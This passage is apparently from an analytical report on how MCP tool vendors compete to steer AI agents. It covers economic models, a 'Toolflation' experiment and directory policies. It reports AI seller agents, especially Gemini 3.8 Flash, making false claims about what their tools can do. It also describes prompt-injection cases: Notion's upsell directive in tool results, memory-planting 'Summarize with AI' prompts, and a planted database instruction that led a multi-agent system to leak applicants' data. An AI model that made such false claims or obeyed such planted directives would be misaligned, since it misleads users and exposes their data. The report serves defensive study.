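Experiments with pairs of similar tools support the first premise, since praise alone changed many of the models' choices. The premise is less certain for real listings, where Blankenstein and colleagues found that a close match to the user's request mattered more than promotional wording. But a vendor can make its listing match requests more closely by claiming that its tool does more, so the finding suggests that vendors will exaggerate what their tools do as well as praise them.

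The second premise is true as far as money goes. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 4,920 chances to rewrite a tool's description, and the model fees came to $239, or about five cents per chance. Lost space can matter more to a vendor. The study's tool store limits descriptions to 300 characters, so a boast can push out a fact that would have attracted suitable requests.

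How much a vendor gains when the agent chooses its tool depends on how the vendor charges. A vendor that charges per call earns more with each call. A document store that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing each call uses, and gains only if heavier use keeps customers or persuades them to buy a larger plan. Such a vendor has less reason to write "always use this tool" and more reason to have the agent mention the larger plan.

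The fourth premise is mostly true when the agent chooses a tool, because the agent usually has only the vendor's text to judge by. An agent can discover a false claim afterwards, when the result lacks the promised data, and then try another tool. But the vendor may already have charged for the call, and an agent that doesn't remember the failure can make the same mistake in its next task.

### A game between vendors

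Wang turns this argument into a simple game. There are *N* vendors with identical tools, and each chooses plain text, which is free, or embellished text, which costs *c*. A plain tool has a weight of 1 and an embellished one a weight of *κ*. As in Luce's rule, the chance that an agent picks a tool is that tool's share of the total weight. The vendors compete for a prize *r*, the total value of the agents' custom, so vendor *i* earns

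*r* · *w*ᵢ / Σ *w*ⱼ − *c*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is its tool's weight and *c*ᵢ is either *c* or 0.

Suppose four vendors compete for a prize of 100, and embellishment costs 5 and doubles a tool's weight. The table shows what one vendor earns, depending on how many of its three rivals embellish.

| Rivals that embellish | Earnings with plain text | Earnings with embellished text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
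| 1 | 20.0 | 28.3 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| 3 | 14.3 | 20.0 |

In every row, the vendor earns more by embellishing. All four therefore embellish and earn 20 each, although they would earn 25 each if they all kept their text plain. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone's best individual choice leaves them all worse off. If one vendor goes back to plain text while the others embellish, it earns only 14.3.

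The outcome depends on the cost. When everyone embellishes, each vendor earns *r*/*N* − *c*, and one that switched to plain text would earn *r*/(*κ*(*N* − 1) + 1). No vendor gains by switching as long as

*c* ≤ *r*(*κ* − 1)(*N* − 1) / [*N*(*κ*(*N* − 1) + 1)].

In the example, the limit is 10.7. Wang derives it for the case in which all the rivals embellish, because embellishing adds least to a vendor's revenue there. A cost below the limit therefore makes embellishing the best choice in the other rows too. If embellishing cost 12, two of the four vendors would do it, because a third would gain only 11.9 in revenue.

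Wang also estimated *κ* from the experiments in which a description contained four kinds of praise, and got about 23 for GPT-5.4-nano and 10 for GPT-5.4-mini. With two vendors, praise would then pay unless it cost more than 92% of a vendor's equal share of the revenue for nano, or 82% for mini. These figures are rough. For nano, *κ* was about 5 when the praised tool came first in the list and 130 when it came second, and it was only about 6 in the applications Wang had kept sealed. The exact value matters little when praise costs almost nothing, because any *κ* above 1 then makes it worthwhile.

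In Wang's second result, a directory rewrites every description into the same neutral form and lists the tools in random order. Each tool then has the same chance of selection, 1/*N*, whatever its vendor wrote. In the example, a vendor earns 25 with plain text and 20 with embellished text, so nobody embellishes. The neutral form alone removes the reward for embellishing, and the random order keeps vendors from competing for the places in the list that agents favour.

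### Contests without a fixed stake

Vendors in Wang's game can embellish only once, but real vendors can keep adding claims and testing new wording. The economist Gordon Tullock's 1980 model of a contest allows for this. In the model, each competitor chooses how much to spend, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending.

A vendor that spends *x* while its rivals together spend *S* earns *Vx*/(*x* + *S*) − *x*, where *V* is the prize. One more unit of spending raises its expected revenue by *VS*/(*x* + *S*)², so the vendor keeps spending until that amount falls to 1. If all *N* vendors are alike, then *S* = (*N* − 1)*x*, and each spends

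*x* = *V*(*N* − 1)/*N*².

Four vendors competing for a prize of 100 would spend 18.75 each, or 75 in total. Each would still win a quarter of the agents' business, worth 25, and be left with 6.25 after its spending. Ten vendors would spend 90 in total.

Few vendors would spend three-quarters of their revenue on wording a tool description. There isn't much to spend money on, and praise stops helping once agents already choose the tool almost every time. The competition is more likely to do other harm, such as using up space in the agent's context and making descriptions less useful as a guide to what tools do. That harm falls on the host and its users, who aren't competing, rather than on the vendors.

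### Several vendors steering one agent

The theory of common agency, which Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston set out in 1986, covers situations where several parties try to influence the same agent. Economists call each party a principal, a broader use of the word than Anthropic's. Each principal separately offers the agent a payment that depends on the outcome, and the agent responds to all the offers together. Because the principals don't coordinate, the agent may choose an action that is worse for them as a group than one they would have agreed on.

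Tool providers are in a similar position, except that they don't pay the agent. Payments show how much each principal cares about the outcome. Suppose the tracker's vendor would gain 3 from having the lease in its log, and the document store's vendor would lose 40 if the lease left its service. If both had to pay for influence, the tracker's vendor would offer at most 3, and the store's vendor could easily outbid it. But both can write "must" in their instructions without paying, so a vendor with little at stake can sound as insistent as one with a lot at stake. An agent therefore can't infer from forceful wording that a directive is important.

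### Directives that harm a rival

A vendor can also try to make agents avoid a competitor's tool. Wang's game doesn't cover this, but its arithmetic shows how the incentives change. The table uses the same four vendors and assumes that three of them do nothing.

| What one vendor's text does | That vendor's share | The rivals' shares |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 25% each |
| Doubles its own tool's weight | 40% | 20% each |
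| Halves one rival's weight | 28.6% | 14.3% for the target, 28.6% for the others |
| Halves all three rivals' weights | 40% | 20% each |

Attacking a single rival loses money here, because it costs the vendor 5 and raises its revenue by only 3.6. The two other rivals gain just as much without paying anything. When there are only two vendors, the attacker gets all the benefit, and halving the rival's weight works as well as doubling its own. In a larger group, a vendor does better by attacking all its rivals at once, with wording such as "do not use any other tool for this task".

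Vendors can also lose tasks as a group if they all attack their rivals, which doesn't happen if each only praises its own tool. Suppose the agent has a fifth option, doing the job without any of the tools, with a weight of 1. With plain text, the four vendors together get 80% of the tasks. If all four double their own weights, they get 89%. If each instead halves the weights of its three rivals, every tool's weight falls to one-eighth, and the vendors together get only 33%.

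Attacks may also hurt the user more than praise does. Praise for one tool leaves the agent free to use another in the same task, while a ban can stop it from combining two products that the user deliberately connected. A ban can still help the user if a vendor correctly warns that another program corrupts its files. The competitor has the motive and knowledge to dispute a false warning, but only if it sees the text.

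### A market of real tools

The vendors in these models all have equally good tools. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto published an experiment in which the tools differed. They used real tools from the Apify store, where vendors sell programs that collect data from websites. Ten tools competed to supply data from Amazon and ten to supply data from Instagram.

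Each question asked for one fact about one product or account, such as a product's bestseller rank. Each platform had 360 questions, covering 12 kinds of fact for each of 30 products or accounts. The researchers ran every tool on every product or account beforehand, so they knew which tools could answer which questions. On Amazon, the best tool could answer 92% and the second best 83%, while four tools could answer none. An agent picking at random would have succeeded 28% of the time, and one that always picked a suitable tool would have succeeded 98% of the time.

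AI agents acted as both sellers and buyers. Each tool had a seller agent, which saw the tool's original description, its input schema and a real sample of its output. The seller agent also saw every competitor's current description and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the previous round. Its objective was to get its tool selected more often in the next round, and its instructions did not mention honesty or exaggeration. The buyer agents, Claude Code and Codex, chose tools using only the descriptions, which appeared in a new random order for each question.

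Five models acted as sellers. There were 20 separate markets, one for each combination of platform, buyer and seller model, and all ten sellers in a market used the same model. The first round used the vendors' own descriptions, which the sellers could rewrite before each of the 19 further rounds.

In all 20 markets, sellers came to claim more kinds of data in their tool descriptions, a process the researchers call "toolflation". Every seller model added claims about data that the tool returned for fewer than half of the products or accounts. The vendors' original Amazon descriptions averaged 0.4 such claims. By the last five rounds, the average was between 0.9 and 1.6 for four of the models and 5.6 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

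The next table shows the effect on the most capable tool and on the buyers. The first row gives the results with the vendors' own descriptions, and the other rows give averages over the last five rounds. A range means the two buyer agents had different results.

| Seller model | Best tool's share, Amazon | Buyers' success, Amazon | Best tool's share, Instagram | Buyers' success, Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
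| None (original text) | 63% | 87–89% | 80% | 74–80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 91–92% | 75% | 78–92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 83–93% | 65% | 89–92% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 89–94% | 43% | 90–93% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 87–90% | 86% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 29–31% | 16% | 40% |

Buyers' success collapsed only when Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the descriptions. Its sellers claimed data that their own sample output didn't contain and copied the most popular descriptions. In one Amazon round, six of the ten descriptions opened with the same sentence. The buyers could no longer tell the tools apart, so they chose the first one listed for 61% to 79% of the questions. The list was in random order, so their choices were nearly random too. Tools that could answer almost nothing received between a quarter and two-fifths of the choices.

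One of those tools was a database of contact details for Amazon sellers, which couldn't answer any of the questions. For three rounds of rewriting, its Gemini seller described it roughly accurately, and no buyer chose it. The seller then presented it as a tool for product data, and buyers chose it for up to 53 of the 360 questions in a round. The seller twice went back to describing a database of Amazon sellers, and both times buyers stopped choosing the tool until the seller copied the product tools again. With the same buyer and any of the other four seller models, the tool's description was accurate at the end of the experiment, and no buyer was choosing it.

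Gemini's results depended heavily on the sellers' instructions. In shorter reruns on Amazon, buyers' success was 94% when the researchers added a sentence telling sellers to claim only what their tools return, compared with 41% over the same rounds without it. Buyers' success was 30% when the researchers instead told sellers that their revenue depended entirely on being selected. GPT-5.6 Sol's results barely changed under either instruction. A vendor that uses an AI agent to write its listings may therefore get false claims it never asked for, but it can probably prevent most of them by adding one sentence to the agent's instructions.

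### Cheap talk and mild inflation

Tang and colleagues explain the collapse with the theory of cheap talk, which concerns messages that are free to send and that the receiver can't check. Such messages can still be informative when the sender and receiver want similar things. For example, a vendor that loses money on unsuitable requests has a reason to describe its tool's limits truthfully. The vendors in this experiment had no such reason, because each wanted to receive every question regardless of what its tool could do.

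Suppose buyers start to favour descriptions that mention bestseller rank. Sellers whose tools don't return that information now gain by mentioning it too. Once they all mention it, the phrase no longer helps buyers find a suitable tool, so buyers may as well ignore it. The same happens to any other claim that attracts buyers and that any seller can make, true or not. In the end, the seller of a capable tool earns nothing extra, because they can't prove that their claims are true.

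The theory predicts this outcome for sellers that will make any profitable claim. Four of the five models did not go that far, although false claims could win customers. The researchers attribute this to the models' restraint. But those models may not have worked out which claims would win, because sellers never saw the buyers' questions and started each round with no memory. GPT-5.6 Sol's steady behaviour under pressure fits the researchers' explanation better, but it was the only one of the four they tested this way.

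Mild inflation did buyers little harm, partly because most of the added claims were true. Vendors replaced the vague phrases in many of their original descriptions with lists of specific data, which helped buyers choose between capable tools. Buyers' success ended higher than it began in 11 of the 16 markets with mild inflation and never ended more than seven points lower. The weak tools also kept distinct descriptions, and they received at most 18 of the 7,200 choices in any of these markets.

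Capable tools could also replace one another. If an agent switches from a tool that answers 92% of questions to one that answers 83%, the first vendor loses a customer even though the user is only slightly worse off. The most capable tool lost at least ten percentage points of its share in seven of the ten combinations of platform and seller model. Escalation can therefore hurt the vendor with the best product long before users notice a difference. Some of these shifts also depended on which agent was the buyer. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the seller on Amazon, the best tool ended with 90% of Claude Code's choices and 8% of Codex's.

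These results also show a limit of Wang's neutral rewriting. If a directory gave all ten Amazon tools the same description, vendors would have no reason to exaggerate, but buyers would succeed only about 28% of the time, much as they did after the Gemini sellers copied one another. A useful rewrite has to remove the praise and keep the true differences, so someone must check which claimed differences are true.

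The experiment probably makes false claims more profitable than they would be elsewhere. Buyers could not see vendors' names, prices or past use, and they couldn't switch to another tool after a bad choice. Because every vendor in a market used the same model, the results don't show how one exaggerating vendor would do against nine restrained ones.

### Notion's upgrade offer

Notion, a well-known maker of software for notes and documents, has an MCP server that limits how many database queries a workspace can run in an hour. On 24 November 2026, a Reddit user posted the error message that the server sent when the user's agent reached this limit. According to *Ads in MCP Tool Results* (yahhi, 2026), the agent found the data another way and finished the task, but ended its answer with a "Try it free" link to a paid plan. The user thought Claude was running a promotion until the agent explained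 that it was following Notion's message.

The message included a field named `surface_even_if_fallback_succeeds`, set to true, and another marking the disclosure as required. It told the agent to mention the limit once in its final response, explain that the paid plan allowed more use, and present the offer as a compact link with a specified label. None of these fields is part of the MCP specification. *Notion's MCP server tells your AI agent to upsell you* (Botmonster Tech, 2026) reports that the offer appeared in both Gemini and Claude.

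The tool's definition also included an instruction to follow the guidance in the result if the agent reached the limit. Definitions usually arrive in the system message, so that instruction could give Notion's later message more weight than a tool result would have by itself.

Notion's text seems to have become more forceful over several months. In logs and notes from public code repositories, yahhi found a short error code in July, an error with a "learn more" link in September and the full set of instructions by 11 November. Botmonster Tech wrote on 28 November that Notion had made no public statement about the offer. Neither account shows why Notion changed the text or describes a rival vendor's involvement, so the case is evidence that a vendor's demands can grow, but not that competition was the cause.

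A user whose agent hits a limit may want to know about it, and yahhi considers it fair for a server to mention that a paid plan would lift the limit. The offer is harder to justify when the agent has already finished the task without the blocked query. The message also appeared in the agent's own voice, so the user blamed the wrong company.

The same tactic would cause more trouble if many vendors used it. One offer at the end of an answer is a small nuisance, but an agent with ten such services could add ten offers to the same answer. Each vendor would gain from its own offer, while all of them would share the loss if users stopped reading to the end.

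### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

Companies also try to influence assistants that have no connection to their services. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported on websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asks for a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it can affect answers to unrelated questions weeks later.

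Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 60 days of links from email traffic. The companies worked in fields that included finance, health and law. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts were written to save whole passages of marketing copy. Companies needed little skill to copy their competitors, because free software for making such buttons was available. Its marketing called the technique a "growth hack".

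These companies were website owners, but tool providers have the same incentive. An assistant may treat a saved instruction as the user's own preference. The company's text would then outrank a tool description, because a user has authority over the agent and a vendor has little. A vendor whose praise no longer works against competitors' praise could try to gain that authority by getting an instruction saved, instead of adding more superlatives.

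Microsoft counted attempts and did not report a success rate. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The figures show that ordinary companies will use such methods when doing so takes little effort, but not how much business the companies gained.

### What holds vendors back

Concern for reputation can discourage vendors from exaggerating. If a tool fails to do something its description promised, the user may remove it, and a well-known vendor could also lose sales of its other products. This works only if someone remembers the failure and connects it with the vendor. If the agent keeps no memory between tasks, the host, the directory or the user has to keep the record. Reputation also restrains false claims more than empty praise, because a failed call can't disprove a vague term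 like "world-class".

A directory can also remove vendors whose text breaks its rules. In the example with four vendors, a lone embellisher earns 35 instead of 25. Suppose the directory catches the embellisher with probability *p*, and a caught vendor loses all its revenue for that period after already paying 5 for the text. The embellisher then expects to earn 40(1 − *p*) − 5, which is less than 25 if *p* is above 25%. A longer removal would deter vendors even if the directory caught fewer of them. But if the directory catches only a few offenders and lets them return the next day, embellishing is still more profitable than following the rules.

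Vendors that compete for years might keep their text plain without any outside rule. Suppose all four write plain text on the understanding that, if one embellishes, the others will do so from then on. The first to embellish gains 10 in that period, then loses 5 in every later one because it earns 20 instead of 25. If a vendor values each period's income at *δ* times that of the period before, the later losses are worth 5*δ*/(1 − *δ*). They outweigh the gain when *δ* is above two-thirds, so a vendor with a reasonably long view would keep its text plain.

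Such restraint is fragile in practice. To maintain it, vendors have to see one another's text, which is easy with public descriptions but harder with messages like Notion's that appear only when a customer reaches a limit. They also have to agree on what counts as embellishment, and one vendor's useful detail may look like a boast to another. A newcomer has no customers to lose and may plan to stay for only a few months, so it can gain by embellishing at once. The established vendors must then embellish too or lose customers to it.

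## What directories and agent builders can do

Vendors have little reason to restrain themselves, so limits have to come from whoever controls which tools an agent can use and what text the model sees. Anthropic and OpenAI each run a directory of outside tools for their assistants, with rules about what a listing may contain. Agent builders can also design their software so that some conflicts never reach the model.

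### What the two directories forbid

Under Anthropic's Software Directory Policy, tool descriptions "must not create confusion or conflict with other Software in our Directories". A listed service may not interfere with Claude's calls to other tools, or push it to call outside software, unless the user wants this. The earlier policy used "should not" for all three rules and made no exception for the user's wishes.

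Under its more specific checklist for vendors, Anthropic rejects descriptions that promote products, are meant to override system instructions or direct Claude to behave in ways unrelated to the tool's function.

OpenAI's directory lists plugins, which can contain an MCP server, skills or both. The "Fair play" section of OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbids text that would "manipulate how the model selects or uses other plugins or their tools", such as an instruction to prefer one plugin. The ban covers titles, descriptions, annotations and every other field the model can read. OpenAI also tells vendors to avoid tool names like `pick_me` and `best`. Plugin descriptions may not include unverifiable claims, a rule that would exclude much of the praise that swayed models in Wang's tests.

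Either set of rules would settle the dispute between the notes tool and the security scanner, because neither vendor could demand the first call. In the lease example, both vendors might have to change their text. Anthropic forbids a service to collect more of the conversation than it needs, "even for logging purposes", but the tracker's vendor wants the content of every action. The vendor could reply that its product is meant to keep a full log. The document store's ban on sending content to other services arguably interferes with Claude's use of other tools. Removing both instructions would end the conflict, but the agent would lose a hint that the lease is confidential.

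The rules also exclude some useful cooperation, such as saving database exports with another provider's file tool, which is a sample instruction from the MCP project. OpenAI forbids plugins from relying on other plugins in this way, and Anthropic allows it only if the user wants it.

Some conflicts would remain even with perfect enforcement. If the airline's and the hotel chain's servers each refuse a booking until the customer has booked with the other, deleting a sentence from either description won't resolve the conflict.

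### How the companies check

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Before listing | Automatic scan | Automatic scan, then review by OpenAI's team |
| Test of how the tools work | Only for listings with the "Verified" label | Part of the review for plugins with an MCP server |
| Vendor changes a tool's description | The new text can reach Claude as soon as the vendor deploys it | The old text stays live until the new text passes automatic checks |
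| Vendor changes what a tool returns | Takes effect at once | Takes effect at once |
| Tool added by hand | No review | No vetting, but some automatic screening |

A service that passes Anthropic's scan is listed as "Community" by default. If users find a service especially useful, Anthropic may then select it for a closer review, in which people test each tool. Anthropic warns users that even this review is not a security audit.

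OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires a vendor with an MCP server to supply five test cases in which the plugin should act and three in which it shouldn't. Since the vendor writes the cases, they are unlikely to include a rival's plugin. A reviewer could therefore approve the tracker and the document store separately without seeing them in one context.

Checking for conflicts between listings would be a much larger job. The security company PromptArmor counted 535 Claude connectors (Anthropic's term for listed services) and 1,933 ChatGPT ones at the end of June 2026. That makes about 143,000 pairs to check in Claude's directory and 1.9 million in ChatGPT's, not counting groups of three. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes a check of this kind.

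Anthropic bans services that serve ads. OpenAI lets a plugin explain that a feature needs a different plan, but not promote an upgrade. These rules cover tool results as well as tool descriptions, but results are harder to inspect. A message like Notion's offer appears only after a customer reaches a usage limit, which a reviewer with a test account might never do.

Little is known about enforcement, and there seems to be no public count of listings that Anthropic or OpenAI has rejected or removed for steering agents away from competitors. According to Anthropic's *What is MCP?*, the most common reason for rejection is missing annotations, an unrelated problem that accounted for 30% of rejections. Anthropic reserves the right to remove any listing for any reason but accepts no obligation to monitor listings. Automatic scans can also block harmless services. In the forum thread *MCP connector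 rejected with {“detail”:”Connector is not safe”}*, a reply on OpenAI's behalf acknowledges that the company's scanner had wrongly flagged connectors that only read internal directory data.

Listings change quickly after approval. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports that 931 of 2,517 connectors changed between mid-May and the end of June. Vendors rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions. After ChatGPT added a field for general instructions to the model, 283 connectors began supplying them. One vendor, Aleph, told agents to call its feedback tool whenever "a tool" gave wrong or incomplete results. Read literally, that includes other companies' tools, and PromptArmor points out the feedback could contain sensitive data. PromptArmor sells monitoring of such changes, so it has an interest in making them look alarming, and many of the rewrites may have been improvements.

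The admission rules do not apply to tools that users or companies add by hand. In Claude, anyone with a server's address can add it as a custom connector, which Anthropic does not review. Anthropic suggests that vendors list a version with cautious settings and give large customers a separate address with wider permissions. One customer may then receive text that has passed a scan, while another receives text from the same vendor that has not. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) states that the company does not vet custom MCP apps, though it screens their prompts, blocks known malicious domains and checks actions that change data.

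### Loading tools only when needed

Agent builders can keep most providers' text out of the context until a task needs it, as Claude Code does by default. *Parallax* (2026) describes an agent system that does this with whole groups of MCP tools.

This measure relieves overcrowding and removes conflicts with tools that the task doesn't involve, so it can keep the lease out of the tracker's log. The conflict returns when the user asks for a summary of the lease and an update to the project tracker, because that task needs both tools.

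This requires an extra search, which can miss relevant instructions. If the firm's regulator required the log and the search missed the logging rule, the agent would break that rule. Vendors can also compete to appear in searches by writing descriptions that match many requests, since those descriptions will load more often.

A host can keep the records it needs without any vendor's help. *Parallax* keeps its own log of every action the agent proposes, and each entry includes a code computed from the one before, so later tampering is detectable. The agent can't read or change the log. A firm with such a log could check what happened to the lease without sending a copy to the tracker.

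### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a design that separates deciding what to do from reading material that outsiders wrote. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) and later work describe the process in four steps.

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a program that lists the tool calls.
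2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs to make sense of outside text, a second, "quarantined" model reads it. This model can't call tools.
4. The interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security policies before every call.

For the lease, a simplified program might look like this.

```
lease = docs_open("Leeds lease")
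summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this lease", lease)
docs_save(summary, folder="Leeds office")
```

The privileged model never receives the lease. An instruction hidden in the lease to email its text to a stranger could distort the summary, but it couldn't add an email to the program. CaMeL therefore deals well with conflicts between the user's request and directives in tool results.

It does much less for conflicts between tool descriptions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) counts tool descriptions among the trusted information that may shape the plan. The planner has to read something about each tool to use it, so it would read the tracker's demand and the document store's ban together, and might add a line that logs the summary. Invariant Labs' false description of an email tool would reach the planner the same way.

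The policy check can still keep the lease private. The interpreter tracks that the summary derives from a stored document, so a rule allowing such text to go only to the document store would block the log entry. Someone at the firm has to write that rule, which means deciding the conflict in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their own tests without policies because any choice of policy would have been arbitrary.

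OpenAI offers business customers a simpler control that limits what the model may put in a tool's fields. An administrator can, for example, restrict an email tool to addresses at approved domains. That would stop email from going to an attacker at any other domain, even if a hostile tool description misled the model. But the control doesn't track where a value came from, so it would be a clumsy way to keep the text of a lease out of a log that accepts free text.

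### A separate context for each provider

A builder can also give each provider its own agent. A central agent, called an orchestrator, reads the user's request and passes each part of the work to an agent that sees only one provider's definitions. The builder can write the short descriptions of these agents that the orchestrator sees.

One vendor's description then can't directly change how the agent uses another vendor's tool. The database company's preference for tabs never reaches the agent that works with the testing company's tools. In the lease example, the orchestrator has the document agent summarise and file the lease. It sends nothing to the tracker's agent, so that agent logs nothing.

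Each handover requires another model run and can lose information. The document store's warning stays with the document agent, so if the user later asks for a progress report in the tracker, the orchestrator might include the summary without having received any restriction. The instructions would still conflict, but no agent would have received both of them.

Agents can also pass hostile text to one another in the data they exchange. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each using CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applications on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to send the data to an outside address. The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted, but the orchestrator put the summary inside its request to the third agent, which handled messaging. That agent trusted the whole request as coming from its user,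 so it also emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

The researchers send requests and outside data through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's planner never reads the data. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The agents completed fewer tasks under the stricter design, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. These attacks came through outside data, so the figures don't show how the design would handle a hostile tool description.

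### Pinning approved descriptions

Pinning means a host stores the description someone approved and keeps using it until someone approves a replacement. The host periodically fetches the provider's current text and compares it with the stored version. If they differ, the host can warn the user, block the tool or hold the new text for review.

OpenAI pins the definitions of published plugins and scans their servers daily. In an example from OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, a vendor adds a tool called `create_note`, changes its `search` tool and deletes `archive_note`. The next scan removes `archive_note` immediately. If the new tool passes the automatic checks but the change to `search` doesn't, users get `create_note` and keep the old version of `search`. The vendor can see the held text beside the live definition and appeal.

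This protects users against a vendor that adds demands after its tool is approved. If the tracker's vendor added its logging sentence a month after the firm installed the tool, a host with pinning would keep using the old description. A host that pinned only descriptions would not block the same sentence in the server's general instructions, but OpenAI reviews those too.

Pinning doesn't resolve conflicts in text that someone has already approved, and a reviewer who doesn't see the document store's sentence may well approve the tracker's, because it looks reasonable on its own. Pinning also doesn't cover results, because OpenAI keeps a copy of the tool's definition but not of the program behind it. A vendor can therefore change what its tool does or returns while the approved description stays the same.

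The burden falls mostly on honest vendors, who must keep their servers compatible with old definitions while they wait. Before OpenAI automated the process, jbrodriguez asked in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin* why a small change to one description hadn't appeared in ChatGPT. The answer was that the change needed a new submission and another review. Such delays are a nuisance even for spelling corrections, and they become a risk when the update adds a safety warning.

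### Publishing what tools return

Directories and researchers can also run the tools and publish the results. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) did this to look for advertising. They found 101,363 public MCP servers that required no login. Using inputs written by a language model, they called 355,460 tools that appeared only to read data. About 60% of those tools returned something usable.

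Ads were rare. The researchers confirmed them in the descriptions or other metadata of 495 servers and in the results of 226, with 142 servers in both groups. The other 84 servers that returned ads, more than a third, showed them only when someone ran the tools, so a directory that read only descriptions would have missed them.

Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads had an explicit sponsored label, and about two-thirds of the links hid their destination. When the researchers kept the same subject but asked as a buyer, many tools returned different paid links, so a useful record needs several kinds of request for each tool.

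Pouryousef and colleagues propose that MCP results carry a standard mark on each paid item, stating who the advertiser is, why the item was selected and where the link really leads. The host could show these details to the user even if the model left them out of its answer. Wang's trials of sponsored labels suggest that a mark would also make agents choose the item less often, though not eliminate the choice entirely. The scheme would rely on vendors to mark their own ads, but a directory could compare the marks with the links in its records.

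Records help most when a tool's description is false or incomplete. They could show that a tool lacks the data its vendor promises. A directory that rewrites listings in neutral language needs that information to keep the true differences between products. But an agent can't use records to decide which of two honest, conflicting directives to follow.

Pouryousef and colleagues also couldn't test servers that require a login, and they avoided tools that change data, which would exclude `tracker_log`. A directory is better placed to test both, because Anthropic and OpenAI already require vendors to provide test accounts. It could ask an agent to summarise a sample contract with the tracker installed, and publish what the tracker received. Testers can also examine the software itself. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) presents a program that checks a server's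 code and descriptions for risky powers before anyone installs it, and can run the server in an isolated environment to confirm what it finds.

### Whether directory owners can be fair referees

Anthropic and OpenAI sell models, and they build features that compete with the tools in their directories. A company in that position might enforce its rules more strictly against rivals than against partners or itself.

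Some of the rules give reason for this suspicion. OpenAI wants plugins to offer functions "not natively supported" by its own products. If OpenAI added a document store to ChatGPT, it could cite that rule against the vendor in the lease example, even if the vendor's description was fair. OpenAI also chooses which plugins appear on the directory's main pages, and vendors can't apply to be included.

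Anthropic describes its directory as a "level playing field", with no fees, no preferred connectors and one review process for everyone. The same page mentions strategic partnerships, which Anthropic initiates and vendors can't apply for. Anthropic ranks listings by usage, which favours products that are already popular. Claude can also suggest any listed connector during a conversation, but if two document stores would suit the task and Claude suggests one, it is choosing between rivals.

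A host can't avoid setting some rule, because it has to list the tools in some order and decide which text to load, and both affect how models behave. If it sets no rule about wording, vendors with the most forceful wording or the best placement gain an advantage. The host's owner also has a commercial reason to be fair, because users may leave an assistant that keeps choosing poor tools.

This is a good argument for having rules, but a weaker one for letting the owner alone apply them. A ban on mentioning rivals leaves little room for favouritism, since anyone who can read a tool's description can see whether it complies. Outsiders have a much harder time checking decisions about what counts as a native function or which plugin deserves promotion. The owner could apply the same rules to its own tools and publish its reasons for removals. Independent records of what tools return would let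 a rejected vendor compare its product with those the owner accepted.

Vendors can also bypass the directory, since users can add tools by hand, but this only partly limits the directory owner's power. Anthropic never has Claude suggest a custom connector, and in ChatGPT's business workspaces only owners and administrators can add custom apps. OpenAI itself handles appeals from vendors it rejects.
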